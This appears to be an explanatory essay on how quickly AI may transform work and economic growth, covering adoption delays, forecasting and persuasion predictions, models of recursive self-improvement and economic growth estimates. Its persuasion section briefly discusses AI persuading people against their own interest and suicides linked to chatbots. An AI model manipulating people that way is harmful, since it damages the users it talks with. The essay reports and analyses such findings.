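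Sarma and colleagues describe people who expect AI to spread quickly because highly capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Competition between firms and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt them. Sarma and colleagues also list factors that could slow adoption: regulation, liability, the need to build factories and robots, and opposition from workers and voters.

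In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to overturn most assumptions about what it can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles would be external to AI.

The essay's answer works for some of the limits it lists but not for others. Unreliability depends on the AI itself, as does much of the time people spend learning to use it, because a better system needs less explaining. AI is also getting better at writing the software around a model. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, reports that Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is one product from a company with unusual access to AI, but it undermines the claim that building products must stay slow.

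Other limits are external. AI can draft an application to a medical regulator in minutes, but it can't shorten a five-year trial of patients' survival to one year. It may help a hospital plan new shifts, but it doesn't give the hospital the power to impose them on its nurses.

Installing AI still takes a lot of human work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-equipment maker John Deere, where they have worked with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. If AI learns to do this work, AI companies should need far fewer engineers for each new customer. Such a drop would be better evidence than another high benchmark score that the delay will be shorter.

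### A system that does the whole job

An electric motor replaced only a drive shaft, but an AI system that did everything an employee does could take the employee's place in the organisation, with the same inbox, manager and deadlines, so the firm might need very little redesign.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that AI systems with the abilities of human employees would spread extremely quickly because they would be easier to hire than people. They could read a company's files within minutes and pass on what they learned to other copies. Hiring a person is also a risk because employers can't fully judge the person's ability in advance, whereas they could copy an AI worker that had already done the job well.

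Narayanan's favourite counterexample is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades. In his slides, Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

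Radiology is good evidence against predicting a job's future from its most visible task. It is weaker evidence against Patel, who was talking about AI that can do the whole job. Software that reads scans doesn't discuss an unusual case with a surgeon or take responsibility for a mistake. But even a system that could do the whole job might need new rules about who is responsible for its mistakes, because hospitals and courts are used to dealing with negligent doctors.

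A system can also do a whole job and still need a lot of preparation. In May 2026, Google claimed that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not published the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so outsiders couldn't tell how much human work was involved or whether the agents had copied existing code. Narayanan and his colleagues still saw it as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The case fits Narayanan's prediction that people will spend most of their working time specifying what AI should do and controlling it, which would itself be a considerable reorganisation of work.

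### Friction or missing ability

Firms may be slow to adopt AI because change is difficult, even when the technology is valuable, or because AI is not yet good enough to be worth the trouble. Patel favours the second explanation. He points out that AI companies' revenue is tiny compared with the wages of the world's office workers, and infers that their models still lack many of those workers' abilities. If he is right, slow adoption now is a poor guide to adoption once models have those abilities. On his view, the transformation could come early or late, but it would be fast when it came.

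Small improvements in ability can cause large changes in usefulness. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job only 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.9%, it succeeds 99% of the time. An employer might sensibly refuse the first system and buy the last. Purchase records alone would then show years of low adoption followed by a rapid increase.

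Early trials showed that AI's limited abilities were an obstacle to adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse than those without it on a task beyond them. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Developers have since replaced the models used in both trials, so the results are better evidence about why adoption was slow then than about how useful AI is now.

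The medical evidence is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American Medical Association surveys in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They interpret this as a slow change in professional habits, but doctors may have tried the models of the time and correctly decided not to rely on them.

A better test is whether use jumps after the models improve a lot, as it should if limited ability was the main obstacle. American workers who use AI spend about as much time with it as they did in late 2024, despite enormous progress in the models, which suggests that friction is holding back use. But large companies have recently started using more AI agents. This suggests that limited ability was the obstacle there, because hardly any earlier agents could do much useful work. Both explanations are probably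 right for different kinds of work.

New firms offer another test because they have no old routines to abandon. If friction is the main problem, firms that build their operations around AI from the start should quickly outperform established rivals, but starting from scratch won't help much if AI lacks the necessary abilities. Sarma and colleagues doubt that ordinary adoption figures can settle the dispute, and think it may remain open until far more capable systems meet real obstacles.

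### Forecasting and persuasion

Firms might overcome friction quickly if AI were so much better than people that they had to use it. Computers are already that much better at chess. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human partner adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess. They argue that in many tasks, trained people with good tools already perform about as well as possible, because the rest of the outcome depends on chance.

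"AI as Normal Technology" makes two predictions that test this claim. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The comparison is particularly with teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. The second is the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Neither prediction has an end date.

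The argument about chance is easiest to see with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. For a single event, it is

(p − o)^2

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. Someone who says 80% has an average error of 0.22. No amount of intelligence can get below 0.21, and a fairly ordinary forecaster is already close to it.

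But the lowest possible average error depends on the information available. If better polling shows that half of such events have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, it falls to about 0.15. So the prediction partly depends on whether AI can find information that people with simple tools would miss.

Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they don't think biology sets the limit, since training, data and tools have all improved human forecasting and AI may improve it further. This is a fair clarification, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because AI can hardly beat a human team that can use any AI it likes. The prediction can still be tested to some extent because it restricts the team to "simple" tools.

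*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that both predictions are already proving false. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. A linear extrapolation suggested that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027.

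This doesn't falsify the prediction as worded. The median member of the public is not a trained forecaster, and the models still trailed the people closest to the standard Narayanan and Kapoor set. Even if the models draw level with them in 2027, they won't have meaningfully outperformed them. But if the models keep improving at the same rate after that, the first prediction will fail unless superforecasters really are close to the floor. The essay doesn't specify what margin would count as meaningful, so people could still dispute the result.

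The history of chess is a reason to be cautious about predictions with no end date. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0, but Kasparov won 4–2 and then lost the rematch in 1997. A long plateau in human performance also doesn't prove that the remaining error is due to chance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had stuck at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold raised it to about 90%.

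The evidence on persuasion matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less closely, because the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the individual, was more persuasive than human opponents in most debates. But people can change their opinion in a debate without acting against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside a study in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that reasoning, their prediction would stand even if an AI were better than professionals at raising money for charity.

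The reply also cites suicides linked to chatbots. These terrible cases show that talking to a chatbot may contribute to serious harm, but not how much of the harm the chatbot caused or whether a trained human manipulator would have had less influence. Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves, so this prediction may never get a controlled test. The nearest real-world equivalent would be fraud, if investigators could compare AI swindlers with experienced human ones.

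### Electricity, software or a new employee

Everything belongs to many categories, so a forecast based on past cases depends on which one the forecaster picks. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The table applies several delays from earlier sections to AI, counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

| AI compared with | Delay in the earlier case | Implied date for AI |
|---|---|---|
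| Electricity | About 40 years from the first central power station to the factory productivity surge | Early 2060s |
| The PC | 14 years from IBM's model to the productivity boom of 1995 | About 2036 |
| Cloud computing | Almost 20 years to reach about 30% of companies' computing work | Early 2040s, for partial adoption |
| A new employee | Perhaps a few weeks or months of training | Soon after AI can do the job, whenever that is |

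The last row has no calendar date because the comparison with hiring is about what happens after AI reaches a certain level of ability. Someone could expect that level in 2028 or 2050 and still think adoption would be quick. The other rows begin with a usable but crude product, so their delays include the time engineers spent improving it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search and smartphones are better precedents than the PC because they spread in years rather than decades. Their spread is a good guide to how fast people try a chatbot, but most of their users didn't have to reorganise anything, so it is a poor guide to how fast an insurer reorganises.

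The reply also casts doubt on grouping AI with electricity, since earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI imitates it. It argues that people who dismiss every predicted break with the past could never recognise a real one. That is a fair warning, but the possibility of a break is not evidence that one is coming. The two sides are closer on timing than their titles suggest. The reply accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably nearer the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

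Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Their forecast of "decades" depends on whether the old causes of delay still apply, so it is not a central estimate with a modest margin of error on each side.

Their own evidence should make them cautious about the date. They note that Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast in 2021 that described the next few years' technology very accurately but was broadly wrong about its social effects. They conclude that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society. If so, confident forecasts that those effects will be slow deserve some of the same suspicion as forecasts that they will be fast.

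It makes more sense to choose a precedent for each use of AI than for AI as a whole. Software is a good guide to uses that fit into existing work, but electricity is a better guide when work has to be reorganised. Comparing AI to a new employee is reasonable if it can do an entire job under existing rules, but so far few systems can.

The average delay can be misleading when AI has uses of all three kinds, because it hides how soon the fastest gains could arrive. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 20%, and 30% of that gain comes from systems that employers can take on almost like staff. If those systems spread within five years of becoming good enough, they alone would raise output by 6%, or about 1.2 percentage points of growth a year. The remaining gains could take as long as electrification did.

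## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The usual reason for expecting AI to transform the economy much faster than the industrial revolution did is the belief that AI will take over the research that improves AI, and then much of the research in other fields. Hassabis's forecast of "a decade instead of a century" depends on something like this. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei similarly predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

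The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that even if AI progress became a hundred times slower, the combined research effort of people and AI would still grow far faster than before (quoted in *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*). But more effort doesn't always mean faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors have had to keep increasing their research just to keep progress steady.

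In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves without human help. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether progress would keep speeding up if nobody added human researchers or computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

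### A model of the loop

The usual model adapts a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dS/dt = S^φ × R^λ

S is the level of AI software. If S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work, and φ is below 1 if each percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

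As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling S also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. R then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(φ+λ)

Progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1, or equivalently if

r = λ / (1 − φ)

is greater than 1. In plain terms, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. The table shows two cases in which AI does all the research and the first doubling takes a year. Both set φ at 0.5, with λ at 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other.

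| Doubling of S | Time if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 14 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| **All ten** | **5.2 years** | **24.6 years** |

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because progress still slows down in the right-hand column, where AI has completely replaced human researchers. An r just above 1 would speed progress up only slightly. With φ still at 0.5 and r at 1.05, ten doublings take 9.3 years, compared with ten years at a constant pace.

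The model also leaves out improvements in the ability of AI researchers, because a higher S only gives a company more of them. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this growth in numbers alone a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of progress separately. Efficiency increases the amount of AI research that each computer can do, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so extra copies of an AI system cannot easily replace a person whose judgement the project still needs.

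### Estimates of r

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has roughly tripled every year, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This is exactly on the threshold, so uncertainty in the inputs matters a great deal. The next table keeps their figure for research effort but replaces their estimate of software progress with others they cite.

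| Estimated software progress | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold a year (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold a year (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold a year (the whole development process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold a year (the whole development process) | 2.1 |

Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement that remains after accounting for extra computing power, so the measure, like total factor productivity, includes any measurement errors. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI models. Researchers therefore can't tell from these estimates whether r is above 1.

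### Computers for experiments

The most common objection is that AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If better software gave OpenAI a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait for computing time.

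Economists can represent this with a formula in which computing power, C, and research labour, L, are imperfect substitutes:

R = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a version with ρ at −0.2. If C and L both start at 1 and L then becomes infinite, the labour term disappears and R rises to 0.5^(−5), or 32. Forethought's figure for the maximum speed-up in this version is about 30-fold, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers working on software.

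A 30-fold increase would still fit a year of progress into 12 days. The objection is much stronger if ρ is lower, since the limit falls to less than 6-fold at ρ = −0.4 and to 2-fold at ρ = −1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour substitutes easily for computing power, so AI research could speed itself up without many more computers. The second accounts for the growing size of the experiments that leading AI systems require, and finds that labour can hardly replace computing power.

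Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

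Training the final model may be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many software improvements have helped mainly at very large scale. In the extreme case, with T as the computing power used for training,

capability = min(S, T) × T

Once S is larger than T, better software adds nothing until the company buys more computers. But companies expected to buy more computers throughout this period, so their researchers had little reason to look for methods that didn't require more. Judging from this history may therefore lead us to overestimate how much AI progress depends on scale.

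### The time each round takes

Equations like the one for dS/dt treat feedback as instantaneous, although a company has to design, train and test a better model before that model can do any research. Forethought's paper on the dynamics calls the length of one round of this the generation time. The paper uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers speeding up the computers they run on. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

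The example produces infinite improvement in a finite time only because the rounds become shorter without limit. In the earlier case with r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 6.3 years. If each round takes at least three months, only 25 rounds fit into that time, so the total improvement is finite.

This rules out infinite progress but not very fast progress. If each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, growth can be faster than exponential even when the rounds never get shorter. Forethought regards this as the default form of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a more capable model may not make the next round of research proportionally more productive, because some of the potential gain may be lost.

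### What AI contributed by 2026

The best-known measure of AI's progress is METR's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* reports that the horizon had been doubling every seven months and that the most recent doubling took only four. However, most employers need a much higher success rate, and the tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check.

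A faster trend also isn't evidence of a feedback loop by itself, since AI could improve faster simply because companies are spending more on it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of leading AI companies has recently grown two- to threefold a year. Evidence for the loop has to come from inside the research process.

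In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its staff first used chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their files by hand, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that its engineers added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, because an AI system can write a lot of code without helping to produce a better model.

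Estimates of productivity are lower. Anthropic's researchers put their own gain at about 4x, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely too high. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrongly believed that AI had sped up their work, which is a good reason to be careful with both estimates.

Spending shows that researchers at least find the tools worth paying for. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000, about the cost of another employee in many firms. But spending is an input to research and doesn't measure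 its output.

There is also some evidence about research judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. Judgement matters because a system that can write code but not choose good experiments leaves the slowest part of the research to people.

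### Low-hanging fruit

Results from public tests are less impressive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours and cost around $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models try, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the models started from the 78th record, after people had already found the easy improvements.

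Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but its early haul is weak evidence of whether it can reach the rest. Similarly, an agent could produce a burst of improvements and then stall.

Uneven abilities could have the same effect. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI nearly eliminates the computing power that process needs, the total falls by no more than half. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, which would look much like the start of an explosion.

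### Does the loop sustain itself?

The case with r at 1.5 assumed that research effort rises in proportion to software. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much more productive research becomes as models improve. They measure the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, tripling software efficiency corresponds to a gain of about seven points on the index. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points make research about three times as productive, which requires a productivity gain of roughly 15% per point.

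They estimate the actual gain from two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI was making engineers any faster. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 = 9%

At that rate, tripling software efficiency makes research about 1.9 times as productive, rather than three times. This feedback speeds up research, but progress would still slow down if companies stopped adding people and computers.

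This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The table multiplies r by the 6.5 index points that come with each unit of growth in log software efficiency, and then by the growth in log productivity per index point. A product above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Software progress | Researchers twice as productive | Researchers four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
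| 2.5-fold a year | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes, and it is probably too favourable, because making researchers four times as productive doesn't quadruple everything else that research needs. However, the 9% is an average over a period when AI was rapidly becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold.

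Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't currently sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon. In METR's note, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This reading seems right, because the evidence gives reason to doubt that an explosion had started by mid-2026 but doesn't show how far away one is.

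Forecasts vary as well. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, though he describes his view as reluctant. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective computing power (hardware and software combined) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These forecasts aren't directly comparable with Clark's, because AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, as in the case where r is 0.5.

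### From the laboratory to the economy

AI doesn't have to be good at most jobs to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow capabilities may improve much sooner because a computer can check the results. An AI system can test a thousand versions of a training program overnight and keep the fastest, while a hospital can't test ways of running a ward on that scale.

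A narrow acceleration in AI progress could bring breakthroughs in mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry while most industries changed slowly. Even if AI also improved at ordinary work, firms would still have to reorganise before they gained much from it.

Progress on narrow tasks could lead to progress on broad ones in several ways, most directly through a discovery that applies to both. For example, a system optimizing only for its benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from very few examples during use. That would help with work where training data is scarce, such as learning how a particular insurer handles unusual claims.

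Better models also earn more, and AI companies can spend the extra revenue on chips and data to build still better models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that this economic loop and the research loop reinforce each other and can together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could alone.

But the economic loop also exposes the laboratories to delays outside them. Investors currently pay for most of the spending, so it can run ahead of revenue only while they expect large profits. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research turns out to need many more computers, slow adoption by customers and local opposition could delay it too, and Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks would then apply inside the laboratories as well.

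The compressed century would require AI to speed up research in general, as well as AI research. Suppose thinking takes 40% of the time in developing a drug, and laboratory work and trials take the other 60%. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, development would be only 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). To fit a century of such work into a decade, the parts that AI couldn't speed up would have to account for less than a tenth of the original time. AI might reduce their share by choosing better experiments, so that researchers needed fewer of them, or by designing robots that ran them faster. Hassabis and Amodei are counting on gains of this kind as well as on faster AI research inside their own companies.

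## What each framing predicts for economic growth

Economists have used all three comparisons to estimate how much AI will add to annual economic growth. The estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 30 points or more, although most start from similar theory. Economists disagree about how much of the economy's work AI will do and how much the work left to people will hold back the rest.

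### A few tasks, somewhat cheaper

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises the economy's productivity by those tasks' share of output multiplied by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu expects AI to affect tasks worth about 4.6% of output within ten years and to cut their cost by about 14%:

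0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity is then 0.66% higher after a decade, which adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, a small effect even for a single product.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula but gets a result ten times as large. The table breaks both estimates into their parts.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central case | Aghion and Bunel, highest case |
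|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth the cost | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the tasks' cost | About 53% | 57% | 57% |
| **Gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **12.4%** |
| **Added growth per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** | **1.24 points** |

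Aghion and Bunel's change to the second row is reasonable. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at current prices, so using it for the next decade assumes AI won't get cheaper. If the cost of computing keeps falling by 22% a year, the same study implies about 50%.

The first row makes the most difference, and Aghion and Bunel's figures there are less well supported. Their 60% comes from research that compared AI's abilities with the abilities that jobs require, which is a loose test of whether AI would save anyone time. They then apply a 40% saving, taken from studies of programming, professional writing and customer service, where AI is unusually helpful. AI probably wouldn't save as much across 60% of the economy.

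Acemoglu's estimate already looks too low. His inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of all labour by the mid-2030s (4.6% × 27%), but by spring 2026 American workers reported that it was saving them 2.2% of their work hours. People misjudge the time they save, but unless these workers reported nearly double the true saving, AI already saves at least as much labour as his inputs imply for the mid-2030s.

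Other estimates lie between these two. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, OECD, 2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth for ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with an adoption path taken from earlier technologies. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), this makes output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Most of the yearly boost to growth has gone by 2075, as one would expect of a level effect.

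All of these calculations count savings on work that people already do. They leave out new products and any effect of AI on research. Aghion and Bunel say their figure may be a lower bound because it omits the effect on research.

### Copying an earlier boom

Aghion and Bunel also use a simpler method, assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier general-purpose technology did. In Europe, output per worker grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when electricity was changing factories. In the United States, productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year during the computer boom. AI would therefore add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth if it resembles electricity and 0.8 if it resembles computing. Over ten years, that would make output about 14% or 8% higher.

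Growth fell back after both booms, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to growth to fade in the same way once everyone has adopted it.

This method's estimate depends on which precedent is chosen. It credits the whole of each boom to one technology, although Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war. The predicted timing depends even more on the choice of start date. Aghion and Bunel estimate that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and they count AI's thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so the gains are due about now. Counting from ChatGPT would put them in the early 2050s.

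### Where 30% a year comes from

"Explosive growth" usually means that world output grows by 30% a year or more. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on the subject for Open Philanthropy and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) both consider what happens if AI can replace people in research as well as production.

The earlier example of an economy run entirely by machines and AI shows how such a high figure can arise. With no workers to run short of, the economy grows at

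g = s × (Y/K) − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, Y/K is what each dollar of equipment produces in a year, and d is the share of equipment that wears out. In the example, s was 25%, Y/K was 0.4 and d was 5%, so growth was 5%, and doubling Y/K raised it to 15%. A second doubling raises it to 35%. One doubling would be enough if people also invested half of their output.

This calculation assumes that equipment can build and run more equipment without human labor, even if the machines aren't far cleverer than people. Automated research would make the doublings come sooner.

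Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Adjustment costs in the model make very rapid expansion expensive. Anyone can change the settings online, but the results are only as reliable as the user's guess about how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of the economy's work.

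Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly a 50% chance by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, according to Karger and colleagues. Regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want could all prevent such growth.

### Weak links

The main objection to these models is that replacing almost all labour may affect growth very differently from replacing all of it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in a 2019 paper that modelled AI as gradually taking over tasks. As AI makes some tasks cheap, the others limit growth. The three economists also found that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research.

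How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose that the economy has two equally important groups of tasks, A and B, and that σ is 0.5. Output, Y, is then given by

1/Y = ½ × (1/A) + ½ × (1/B)

If A and B are both 1, output is 1. If AI then makes the tasks in A, which are half of all tasks, free and unlimited, the first term disappears. That leaves 1/Y = ½, so output only doubles, to 2.

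That result assumes that the people who used to do A do no other work. If they were half of the workforce and all moved to B, B would double as well and output would reach 4. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends partly on whether displaced workers can switch occupations, such as from accounting to nursing.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the case where nobody moves. Output is multiplied by

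(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income that currently pays for the tasks AI takes over. The table shows what the formula gives when AI becomes infinitely productive at those tasks.

| Tasks AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of output) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
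| Half of all tasks | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 1 the gain is infinite in every row because no task is essential. People who disagree only about σ can therefore predict anything from a modest gain to an infinite one.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and test values from 0.1 to 0.5. They also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital replaces labour. These values fit how the economy has worked so far, but people redesign products to avoid scarce tasks. Banks, for example, didn't need faster counter staff once their customers could pay bills online. The elasticity is therefore probably higher over several decades than over a few years.

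Growth can also be very fast with weak links. If AI took over 95% of tasks during the next thirty years, even the lowest figure in that row, 3.6 times, would add more than four percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then slow, eventually to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%.

### One model, two futures

Before using their model to look ahead, Jones and Tonetti applied it to the past. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their model, automation raises productivity because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people. The data behind the estimate are weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the researchers asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

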